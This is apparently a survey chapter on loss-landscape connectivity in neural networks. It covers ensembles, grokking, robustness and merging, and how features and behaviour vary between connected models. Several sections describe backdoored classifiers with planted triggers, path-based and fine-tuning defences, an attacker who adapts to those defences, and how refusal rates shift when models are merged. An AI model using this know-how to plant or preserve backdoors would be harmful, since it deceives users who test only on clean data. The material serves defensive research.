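Fort and colleagues compared networks from the same training run with networks from separate runs under a severe distribution shift. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers, for which none of the ten labels is right. They measured disagreement among five networks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all five give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. It was 0.384 for networks from five separate runs and 0.153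 for five networks from the same run. Networks from separate runs also differed more on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and the gap was wider than on undamaged images. Fort and colleagues didn't measure the loss between networks from the same run, so reading their results as a comparison between one basin and several requires assuming that those networks share a basin.

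Garipov and colleagues took a network that was most of the way through training and continued with a step size that rose and fell in short cycles, saving a copy each time the step size reached its lowest point. Training loss and test error were lower along the straight lines between successive copies than at the copies themselves. Two copies from one such run still gave different labels to 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for separately trained networks, so the linearly connected copies disagreed almost three quarters as often. An ensemble of six copies had an error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for a single network with the same training time.

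In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tried to find the best ensemble that fits in one basin. They trained a network for part of the usual time, made five copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different order. To check that the five were connected, they averaged their weights in random proportions and compared the test accuracy of each mixture with the average accuracy of the five. On CIFAR-100, mixtures of the copies were 0.9 percentage points better than that average, while mixtures of five separately trained networks were 68 points worse. Lion and colleagues therefore judged connectedness by accuracy on held-out images, not by training loss.

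They then tried to make the copies in the basin more varied by training each one to imitate the outputs of a different, separately trained network as well as to give the correct labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for both versions on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The "gain" is the ensemble's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members.

| Five networks from | CIFAR-100: member | Ensemble | Gain | Tiny ImageNet: member | Ensemble | Gain |
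|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 | 55.36 | 62.85 | 7.49 |
| One basin | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 | 55.80 | 59.83 | 4.03 |
| Separate runs, with imitation | 75.20 | 78.42 | 3.22 | 58.65 | 63.29 | 4.64 |
| One basin, with imitation | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 | 58.69 | 62.61 | 3.92 |

With ordinary training, an ensemble from one basin gave about half the gain of an ensemble of separate runs. With imitation, the ensemble from one basin came within 0.6 points of the ordinary separate runs. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough variety to come close to separate runs, but that this variety is hard to find.

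The table supports a weaker version of this. Imitation raised the accuracy of the individual members by almost two points on CIFAR-100, but the gain from averaging them didn't grow. The fair comparison is with separate runs that also learned by imitation. Averaging members from one basin gave 69% of the gain from averaging those runs on CIFAR-100 and 84% on Tiny ImageNet. Staying in one basin does seem to narrow the range of predictions, but much of it remains. When the copies branched off later in training, they were better connected and less diverse.

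If reordering neurons could always bring separately trained networks into one basin, sharing a basin would not limit how much they differ. Li and Shen came close to doing this with pairs of language models with 160 million weights. Lion and colleagues tried it with sets of five image classifiers and failed. After the best reordering they found, mixtures of the classifiers were still 41 points worse on CIFAR-100 than the individual classifiers.

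### Low training loss with poor held-out accuracy

In most of these experiments the connected networks were about equally accurate. But low training loss can go with almost any held-out accuracy, as grokking shows. In grokking, held-out accuracy rises suddenly long after a network has learned its training examples. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* studies this in small transformers that add numbers modulo 97, trained on half of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible sums.

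In a typical run, the network answered all the training sums correctly after about 1,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was near 0.002, but held-out accuracy was still low. Training accuracy then stayed at 100% while the training loss kept falling, because a network can always become more confident in answers that are already correct. The loss was near 0.0002 by the time held-out accuracy approached 99%.

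The proposed explanation for grokking is that the region of weight space with low loss on the training half overlaps the region with low loss on the held-out half, but neither contains the other. The weights first enter the part of the training region outside the overlap, and the slow decline in loss later carries them into the overlap. If they enter the overlap directly, both accuracies rise together and there is no grokking.

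The best evidence comes from changing how the sums were split. In a random split, about half of the held-out sums have their mirror image (5 + 3 for 3 + 5, for example) in the training half. When the researchers kept each mirrored pair in the same half, without changing the network, the optimiser or the number of training sums, held-out accuracy stayed low to the end of training in all ten runs. Grokking returned when only 60% of the pairs stayed together, but not when 70% did.

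A network that adds correctly fits both halves under any split, so the overlap existed even in the failed runs. Those runs ended elsewhere in the training region. The result therefore depends on the geometry and on which solutions training reaches, and the new split may have changed both.

The size of the overlap can so far only be inferred. The researchers trained networks on a harder task, $x^y$ modulo 1997 with $x$ and $y$ below some limit $n$, using up to 121 combinations of step size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). At $n=97$, many runs learned only the training half. As $n$ grew, such runs disappeared, and more runs learned both halves at about the same time. The researchers take this as a sign that more data makes the two regions overlap more. But runs that failed to learn even the training half also became common, and a count of runs measures where training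 goes rather than the size of a region.

They also searched for bad solutions on purpose, which is closer to the question of what the region contains. Each step lowered the loss on one half of the examples and raised it on the other, by combining the two normalised gradients:

$$d = 0.6\,\hat g_{\text{train}} - 0.4\,\hat g_{\text{held-out}}$$

At $n=97$ the search easily found networks with almost perfect training accuracy and almost no held-out accuracy. At $n=1997$ it found none, but it also could no longer fit the training half. Such networks may have become rare, or the search may have become too weak to find them.

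None of these results shows a low-loss path from a network that has memorised its training sums to one that can add. The ten paths traced for addition kept the loss low on all 9,409 sums, so every network on them did well on both the training and held-out halves. The researchers traced one path using only the training half, but it was for a different task ($x^y$ modulo 97). A grokking run comes closest, because it moves from memorising to adding while the training loss is mostly very low. But the loss spikes repeatedly along the way, so the run isn't strictly a low-loss path.

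### Robustness to altered images

An adversarial input is one altered very slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Developers can make a classifier more robust to such inputs by training it on altered images, but this usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked whether this robustness persists along a low-loss path.

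They connected three kinds of pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers: two ordinary, one ordinary and one hardened against attack, and two hardened. They fitted each path by minimizing the ordinary loss on the full training set. Then they attacked nine evenly spaced networks on each path, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and measured the loss on the altered images.

None of the paths had a barrier in the ordinary loss, on training or test images, but all of them had one in the loss on altered images. That barrier was more pronounced when at least one end was hardened. On the path between two hardened classifiers, both ends were robust. The networks between them fitted ordinary images about as well but were easier to fool than either end, so testing only the ends would have overestimated the robustness of the networks between them.

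A short calculation shows why the ordinary loss can miss this. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on an image $x$, let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the pixels, and let $\lambda$ be the largest curvature of the loss as the pixels change. If an attacker may move the image by a distance $\varepsilon$, and $g$ points roughly in the direction of greatest curvature, the worst loss the attacker can cause is about

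$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda$$

A path that keeps the ordinary loss flat holds the first term constant but not $g$ or $\lambda$, because these describe the loss near the training images rather than at them. Zhao and colleagues measured $\lambda$ along their paths and found that it rose and fell closely with the loss on altered images. This curvature concerns changes to the images, so it differs from the flatness of a solution, which concerns changes to the weights.

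The barrier also depends on the path. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a path to the loss on altered images instead, they could connect the same kinds of pairs and stay robust along the path. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) describes a similar case with two classifiers, one made robust to small changes to every pixel and the other to changes with a small total size. An ordinary low-loss path between them did not stay robust to both kinds of change, so the researchers fitted the path to images altered in either way. Fitting a path to one quantity keeps that quantity steady, but other properties of the networks can change along it.

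### Paths that lose a planted trigger

Zhao and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with backdoored classifiers. Such a classifier behaves normally until a trigger appears in the image, in this case a small white block in the corner, and then gives a label an attacker has chosen. The backdoor is hard to notice because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

Researchers fitted a path between two backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, using at most 2,500 clean images that neither network had trained on. The two classifiers had accuracies of 85% and 87% on clean images, and the trigger worked at least 98% of the time on both. With 2,500 images, the network a tenth of the way along the path classified 88% of clean images correctly, and the trigger worked 1.1% of the time. With 50 images, the figures were 63% and 2.5%. For photographs of house numbers, the network a fifth of the way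 along had 96% accuracy and the trigger worked 2.5% of the time with 2,500 images, compared with 82% and 16% with 50.

So a behaviour that both ends share, and that clean test images don't reveal, can disappear a short way along the path. Part of this effect comes from the clean data rather than the path. Fine-tuning one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers on the same 2,500 images cut the trigger's success rate to 1.5%, with 84% accuracy. But on the house numbers with 250 clean images, fine-tuning and the path both gave 89% accuracy, and the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% on the path.

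The loss that stayed low along this path was the loss on clean images. The original training loss is higher in the middle of the path, because the attacker had tampered with the training data and a network that ignores the trigger fits those data worse. The experiment therefore shows that two solutions with equally low loss on clean images can differ in their response to the trigger, but it doesn't show this for solutions with equally low training loss. Clean loss is still the loss a user can measure, since someone who downloads a model usually has only clean examples to test it with.

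In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that two networks could be joined by one path that kept the backdoor and another that lost it. They assumed that an attacker knows about this defence and prepares for it by fitting a whole path to the tampered data. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time everywhere on that path. They then used 2,500 clean images to fit a new path between the same two networks. About a quarter of the way along the new path, accuracy was 90% and the trigger worked 3.8% of the time.

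### Straight lines between fine-tuned models

Curved paths are mostly a research tool. In practice, people who combine language models average the weights directly, which puts the result on the straight line between them. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, this works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base tend to lie in one basin. They give a bound for the model halfway between two others:

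$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)\le\frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$$

Here $\beta$ is a limit on the curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the distance on the right-hand side is small and the average model can't be much worse than the models it averages. Halving the distance makes the bound four times tighter. Two models trained from different random weights are far apart, so the bound is almost uninformative for them.

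It is not always clear which loss should be low on such a line. People often merge models fine-tuned with different rewards, for example one for being helpful and one for avoiding harm. Neither model needs to do well on the other's reward, so the two may not be low-loss solutions of any common task. Song and Zheng also measure the barrier from the worse of the two ends, which is more lenient than measuring it from the linear interpolation between their losses. If the ends have losses of 1.0 and 2.0 and the midpoint has 1.8, the barrier is zero by their measure and 0.3 by the interpolated one.

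The same mathematics applies to behavior. Let $b$ be the probability that a model refuses a certain harmful request, and suppose the curvature of $b$ is at most $M$ in absolute value. Then the refusal probability at the midpoint differs from the mean of the two parents' refusal probabilities by at most $\tfrac{M}{8}\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$. When this bound is small, averaging a model that refuses 98% of the time with one that refuses 10% of the time gives a model that refuses about 54% of the time.

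But $M$ and $\beta$ are separate numbers, and a low barrier in the loss does not limit $M$. Refusal could change abruptly on a line where the loss is flat. For example, if the refusal probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and the score $s$ falls evenly from 4 to −4 along the line, the model refuses 98% of the time at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the middle, and 12% at three quarters. Most of the change happens in the middle half of the line. If the text used to compute the loss contains no harmful requests, the loss can stay flat despite this change.

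*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) studies backdoored classifiers that have been repaired so that the trigger no longer works. It tests the trigger along a straight line from each repaired classifier to its backdoored original, and so between a safe and an unsafe version of the same model. For most repair methods, the trigger's success rate rose back above 20% before the line reached the original. For one method, which used the attacker's real triggered images in the repair, it stayed at or below 2% over the same stretch.

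According to the researchers, the repaired and backdoored classifiers lie in separate basins, so the loss between them is not flat, but the result is still relevant to merging. All the repaired classifiers passed the obvious test, since the trigger failed at their own weights. For most of them, though, mixing in some of the original classifier's weights brought back part of the backdoor. The classifiers whose repair held up along the line between the two sets of weights also better resisted an attacker's attempts to restore the trigger by further training.

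## Models that rely on different features

Two image classifiers can both label photographs of cows correctly when one recognises the animal's shape and the other recognises the grass behind it. Held-out tests can't distinguish them if every cow stands on grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach can. Most studies of low-loss paths don't check which features their networks use. Two studies did, and measured both connectivity and behaviour under distribution shift on the same models. One planted a feature in images, and the other examined language models that had learned different features by chance. In both, the straight line between models with different features usually crossed a barrier of higher loss, although a curved low-loss path could still connect them.

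### What it means to use the same features

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, treat an image as the result of several independent attributes, such as the object's shape and the background. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others as they were. Let $D$ be a data set and $D_{i\leftarrow\alpha}$ the same data with attribute $i$ set to the value $\alpha$. A model with weights $\theta$ is invariant to interventions on attribute $i$ if random changes to that attribute leave the average loss where it was:

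$$L(\theta;D)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,L(\theta;D_{i\leftarrow\alpha})$$

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. The shape and grass classifiers are mechanistically dissimilar because only the shape classifier is invariant to changes of background. Lubana and colleagues also proved that a model invariant to two interventions separately is invariant to both together, so the attributes can be tested one at a time.

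Under this definition, it matters whether a model depends on an attribute, but not how much. In the thermometer model, the weights (½, ½) and (10, −9) each make the estimate depend on both readings, so they count as mechanistically similar. Yet if the second thermometer fails and reads 0 in a room at 20 degrees, the estimates are 10 and 200 degrees. The result also depends on which interventions are chosen, since two models count as similar if they differ only in their reliance on an attribute that none of the interventions change.

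### A planted cue

It is hard to change one attribute of an ordinary photograph and nothing else, so Lubana and colleagues added an attribute they could control. They put a 3 × 3 pixel box in each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the label. In a CIFAR-100 version, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a third data set, called Dominoes, they attached a picture of a piece of clothing to each photograph, always using the same class of clothing for a given class of photograph.

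Networks trained on images with boxes relied on the box and ignored the object, because a box is much easier to learn than the shape of a cat. Networks trained without boxes learned the objects and ignored any box added later. Both kinds of network have low loss on the images with boxes.

The researchers then looked for low-loss paths between a box network and an object network. They tried the straight line, the straight line after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, and a quadratic curve. For the curve they trained a middle set of weights $\theta_m$, much as Garipov and colleagues had done:

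$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta_m+t^2\,\theta_2$$

For two network designs and all three data sets, they found quadratic curves without a barrier. Every straight line had a barrier, even after the reordering. But accuracy on altered images changed along the curves.

If two networks respond differently to a misplaced box, the response must change somewhere along any continuous path between them. Lubana and colleagues proved that, with enough spare capacity, a continuous path without a loss barrier joins any two zero-loss solutions, including networks that rely on different features. A curved low-loss path between two models is therefore not evidence that they share features. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about smooth networks, which requires only one more neuron per layer than the minimum needed to fit the data.

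In their summary, they ask whether a path without a barrier always exists between two models trained with gradient-based methods. They consider first the loss on the original data alone, and then the loss on that data and on every version of it with one attribute altered.

| | Straight line, original data | Curve, original data | Straight line, altered data too | Curve, altered data too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
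| Mechanistically similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanistically dissimilar | No, with rare exceptions | Yes | No | No |

### What a barrier implies, and what its absence implies

The entries for the straight line on the original data combine two claims. One is a formal conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. Equivalently, the conjecture implies that models that use the same features can always be joined by a straight low-loss line once their neurons are in matching order.

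A developer who wants to skip a safety test needs the converse of the conjecture, which is that models joined by a straight low-loss line use the same features. The conjecture doesn't imply this, because it rules out only pairs that use the same features but have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues say their claims leave room for pairs that use different features and have no barrier, and linear models like the thermometer example supply some. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which surveys research on the internal workings of networks. A barrier between two checkpoints suggests that their mechanisms differ, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee that they match.

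Much of the evidence offered for the conjecture that a barrier implies different features supports the converse, that different features lead to a barrier. The experiment with the boxes started from networks known to use different features and found barriers between them, so it did not test the conjecture itself.

The same is true of the main theorem, which concerns a network with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of its ReLU neurons, and data with several features that each predict the label perfectly. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the two labels, and more complex if the labels alternate in bands as the feature's value increases. According to the theorem, if two solutions rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons makes the loss zero all along the straight line between them.

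If the loss is zero all along a straight line between two networks, every neuron must be active on the same training examples at both ends. Zero loss keeps the network's output for each training example constant along the line. That output is an average of the neurons' outputs, each of which either changes at a constant rate or bends once, where the neuron switches on or off. All these bends curve upwards, so they can't cancel in the average. Since the average is constant, no neuron can switch. Lubana and colleagues then argue that features of different complexity require different patterns of active neurons.

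They also tested this kind of network, with 512 neurons, on artificial data containing a simple and a complex feature. A network trained on both features used only the simple one. Its loss rose by 18.8 when they randomised the simple feature and stayed the same when they randomised the complex one. This network was linearly connected to a network trained on the simple feature alone, but not to one trained on the complex feature alone. Two networks that had learned the complex feature from different starting weights were linearly connected after reordering. The pairs that shared a feature had no barrier between them, as the conjecture predicts.

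The conjecture is hard to test for larger networks because finding the best order for the neurons is computationally intractable. Researchers use approximate searches instead, so a barrier that remains may only mean that the search failed. Lion and colleagues, for example, failed to connect image classifiers from separate runs this way, although those networks were trained with the same recipe and may well have used much the same features. Explaining such failures by a difference in some attribute that nobody varied would keep the conjecture true but make it uninformative, since nearly any two networks differ in something if the list of attributes is long enough.

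The converse could have exceptions, because a straight line could join two models that use different features of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues argue that training rarely produces such a pair, because a network tends to learn all the features available to it when they are equally simple. Their argument relies on theoretical results about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and they did not test it on large networks.

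### Fine-tuning that leaves a shortcut in place

Developers are most likely to encounter a straight low-loss line between models when fine-tuning, because a lightly fine-tuned model usually stays close to the original. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images, some of which had boxes, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes through images without boxes. After fine-tuning with a small or medium step size, the network was still linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it responded to altered images much as the original did. With a large step size, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box.

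A barrier also appeared, even with a small step size, when every original training image had a box. That network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to learn new features during fine-tuning. Barriers and changed features occurred together across these runs, which fits both the conjecture and its converse. But shared training history could explain much of the pattern. Yao and colleagues note that straight low-loss lines typically require either a shared early period of training or reordered neurons. A model that has barely moved from its starting point will tend to keep both its features and its low-loss connection to the original, without either causing the other.

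In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on only 2,500 clean images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, of networks that were originally trained on images of which 60% contained boxes. A network that does not rely on the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10%, the rate of random guessing, in the last.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, object swapped |
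|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, step size 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary, step size 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

On images without boxes, the three methods differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tested only on those images would see no reason to prefer one. But when the box is in the wrong place, the accuracy of the ordinary fine-tuned networks falls to 24% or less, and they mostly classify the image by the box rather than the object.

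The ordinary method with a step size of 0.01 worked better on networks trained with boxes in more of the images. When 90% of the original images had a box, accuracy with randomly placed boxes was 49.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 23.6% in the table. This is consistent with the case where every image had a box, since a network that has learned less about the objects has to change more to fit the clean images.

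The connectivity-based method deliberately creates a barrier. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_t\,\big|1-L_{\text{box}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\,\theta_0\big)\big|+\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert m_k^{\text{box}}-m_k^{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $K$ is the number of classes, and $m_k$ is the network's average internal response to images of class $k$. The middle term pushes the loss on box images towards 1 along the straight line back to the original, mostly near its centre. The last term pulls together the responses to images with and without boxes.

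If the barrier changes which features the network uses, removing the middle term should make the network rely on the shortcut again. This happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with the cue kept and the object swapped was 14.6% with the middle term and 81.6% without it. On CIFAR-10, the network trained without the middle term still scored 69.3% with randomly placed boxes, close to the full method's 73.4%, so the last term accounted for most of the effect there. Even with the full method, the network still relied somewhat on the cue on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 65.0% with the cue and 42.7% without it.

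A barrier between two networks doesn't mean they use different features, since reordering a network's neurons would usually create a barrier without changing its features. The experiment is evidence about where fine-tuning goes when a barrier pushes it away from the original network, and in these cases it went to networks with different features.

### Language models in separate clusters

The box in the photographs was an artificial shortcut, and the researchers chose which networks would learn it. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether the seed alone can produce models that rely on different features and have a barrier between them. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, fine-tuned on MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. All runs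 started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The models came from earlier work, which had already found that such runs differed widely on HANS.

HANS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The doctor paid the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer paid the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Another part of the set targets models that accept any complete clause from the original sentence as implied, such as "The doctor slept" from "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left". Juneja and colleagues used the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, so a model that always takes the shortcut scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%.

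They took the five models with the best scores on word overlap and the five with the worst, and measured the loss along the straight lines between them. Models within each group were well connected, but the lines between the two groups crossed a loss barrier. They computed this loss on held-out MNLI examples, and a later check with the training loss found a similar relation to HANS scores. The matching algorithm they tried left the neurons in their original order, so reordering neurons didn't explain the barrier.

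### The convexity gap

To group all the models, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure that would also detect a rise in the loss between two low points on a line, because the ordinary barrier can miss one. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends of a line, 0.30 a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 0.45 in the middle. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50. But the loss rises by 0.15 between the two low points, so training from opposite ends could settle at different low points.

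The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any segment of the line:

$$CG(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1}B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\;\beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

Here $B$ is the ordinary barrier between two points. In the example, the convexity gap is 0.15.

Their definition of a basin is also stricter than one based on pairs of models. For a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, every weighted average of the models in a basin must have a loss at most $\epsilon$ above the same weighted average of their losses. The loss can rise in the middle of a triangle of models even when it is low along all three sides, so checking pairs isn't enough. They proved that the convexity gap between any two models in such a basin is at most $\epsilon$.

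They computed the gap for every pair of models and used a clustering algorithm to group the models so that gaps were small within groups and large between them. They repeated the procedure for two other tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the shifted test uses sentences from different linguistics papers. The table gives the average score in each cluster, with the standard deviation in brackets.

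| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, held-out F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, held-out correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA, shifted correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

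F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed and false matches. The correlation for CoLA is between the model's labels and the true ones. On MNLI, the two clusters differ by half a percentage point in held-out accuracy, but the larger cluster's HANS score is three times the smaller cluster's.

Juneja and colleagues describe the twelve MNLI models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger cluster as sensitive to syntax. The larger cluster also relies on shortcuts, so the two clusters are better described as having different weaknesses. Models in the larger cluster still did worse than guessing on word overlap, averaging 30%, and were more likely than the bag-of-words models to be misled by the shortcut about complete clauses. The researchers attribute this second result to sensitivity to syntax, because a model has to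 recognise clauses before it can be misled by them.

### Why the cluster predicted more than sharpness did

A model's position relative to the centres of the two clusters predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss they could cause by changing each weight by about 0.00001. Sharpness predicted HANS scores poorly, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that low-scoring models sat in sharper minima. The correlation between cluster position and HANS score had an absolute value of 0.65 when they used 256 examples per line, and it was stronger with 512. The correlation was 0.49 when they used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap.

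The difference makes sense because sharpness describes a single model, whereas the convexity gap compares a model with others. Once researchers have tested a few models in a cluster, cluster membership can therefore help predict how the rest behave.

Behaviour still varied widely within a cluster. In the larger MNLI cluster, the standard deviation of the HANS score was 11 percentage points, more than half the 20-point difference between the cluster averages. Testing one model from that cluster would therefore give a developer only a rough idea of how another would do. Models near the boundary also behaved more like those in the other cluster.

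Both clusters extended beyond the solutions that training reached. On the straight lines between models with poor HANS scores, the HANS loss was considerably lower in the middle than at the ends, so by this measure their basin contained models that generalised better than the ones training found. Accuracy didn't always improve with the loss.

A path with low loss on the original task can pass through models that do worse under distribution shift than the models at its ends. Juneja and colleagues fitted curves between clusters, joining a model with a good HANS score to one with a poor score. Loss on MNLI, the original task, stayed nearly constant along the curves, while loss on HANS, which tests distribution shift, rose to a peak. On straight lines between the clusters, the MNLI loss had a peak but the HANS loss did not, so a path with a barrier in the task loss does not necessarily have one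 under distribution shift.

### Different features, or just worse models?

The clusters also differed by half a percentage point on ordinary held-out data from MNLI, a small gap in absolute terms but 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation. This complicates the interpretation, because the smaller cluster could simply contain the runs that went slightly worse, and worse models could also do worse on HANS.

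Juneja and colleagues reply that the HANS scores separate the clusters more cleanly than the MNLI scores do. The best member of the smaller cluster was 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on word overlap, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. They also note that models with better held-out accuracy tended to do worse on the part of HANS about complete clauses, which a difference in general quality wouldn't explain. On CoLA, the one model outside the main cluster had almost the same held-out score as the others and the best score of all 48 models on the shifted data. This is the clearest example of a model in a different basin behaving differently, but it is only one model.

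The QQP results better support the sceptic's view. The best member of the smaller cluster was 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on held-out data, but only 0.6 below it on the rearranged questions. Juneja and colleagues accept that sensitivity to word order may not be what separates those clusters. They also computed the convexity gap and the held-out score from the same held-out examples, which may make the two look more closely related than they are.

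Distance in weight space is another rival explanation. It produced clusters about as distinct as those from the convexity gap, and it also predicted HANS and PAWS-QQP scores. Models further apart usually have higher barriers, so the barrier could be standing in for distance. However, the same increase in the convexity gap generally went with a larger increase in distance for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters. This is evidence for separate basins, because it means one measure isn't just a function of the other. But the data can't show whether the barrier has any predictive value that distance lacks.

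Whatever causes the split, a developer would be unlikely to reject a model over a half-point difference in accuracy. Yet on MNLI, models that differed this little in accuracy handled unusual sentences very differently. The convexity gap would have shown that the clusters differed without any HANS examples, but someone would still have had to test both clusters to learn how.

### Newer models

There is no known replication of either study on language models from 2025 or 2026. Juneja and colleagues found an early sign that the clusters might not persist when they repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining and slightly different settings. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models did much better on word overlap. The convexity gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, but did not divide them into clear clusters with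 different behaviour.

The clusters also depended on how the model was fine-tuned. When the researchers trained BERT's final layer first and then the rest of the network, the gaps shrank and most of the clustering disappeared. They suggest that the separate first stage steers every run into the same basin. Current language models have had far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so they may not split this way on simple grammatical shortcuts. They might still split on subtler features, but this is untested.

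Recent work on linear connectivity mostly doesn't measure which features a model uses. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that transformers joined by a straight low-loss line, after a program matched their parts, consistently generalised better. Better performance doesn't show whether the models reached their answers in the same way. The HANS results are a reason not to assume it, since the BERT models in the poorly performing cluster were also linearly connected to each other.

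*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reprints experiments from 2022 that come closer to testing whether linearly connected models agree. The researchers trained a network for a while, split the run into many branches with different data orders, and finished training each branch. If they split late enough, random mixtures of all the finished networks' weights had lower training loss than the networks themselves, so the whole region between them had low loss. Yet for networks that didn't fit the training data perfectly, the share of examples that every branch got right was well below the branches' average accuracy.

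That measure exaggerates the disagreement when there are many branches. If 300 networks each independently get a random 1% of the examples wrong, all of them are right on only about 5% of the examples, even though any two disagree on at most 2%. The result still shows that straight low-loss lines can join networks that give different answers on the training data itself. Yunis concludes that the ability to mix networks is only loosely related to how similar their functions are. The experiment didn't vary any attribute of the images, so it doesn't show whether those networks relied on different features or made different mistakes with the same ones.

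## Random changes to one model's weights

The experiments described so far compared trained models or points on paths between them. Researchers can also add random noise to the weights of one trained language model and test the result. Making these noisy copies, or neighbours, needs no further training, so researchers can test hundreds of them. Some studies report that a model's abilities stay the same across a wide region around it, while others report many neighbours with different strengths. Nearly all the studies measure task scores rather than training loss, so we are assuming that the neighbours are low-loss solutions.

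### Random directions and the worst direction

The noise changes each weight by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, called the noise scale. Each weight moves a little, but a model with $D$ weights moves a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt D$. With seven billion weights and $\sigma=0.01$, this distance is about 840.

Noise is still a weak test, because it almost never points in a harmful direction. Let $b$ be a measure of behaviour and $g$ its gradient with respect to the model's $D$ weights. To first order, noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight changes $b$ by $g\cdot\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. A step of the same length along $g$ changes $b$ by $\sigma\sqrt D\,\lVert g\rVert$, which is about 84,000 times that standard deviation in a model with seven billion weights.

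Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how a model's scores change as its weights move in a random direction, which they call the "most-case" landscape. Over the same distances, they also measured the "worst-case" landscape, where the weights move in the most damaging direction that an optimiser can find.

### Regions where scores hold steady

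Chen and colleagues moved three language models with seven or eight billion weights along random directions and tested their general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. The scores held steady up to some distance and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the steady region around one model a basin. Unlike the earlier sections, they define a basin by a benchmark score that doesn't change, without using the training loss.

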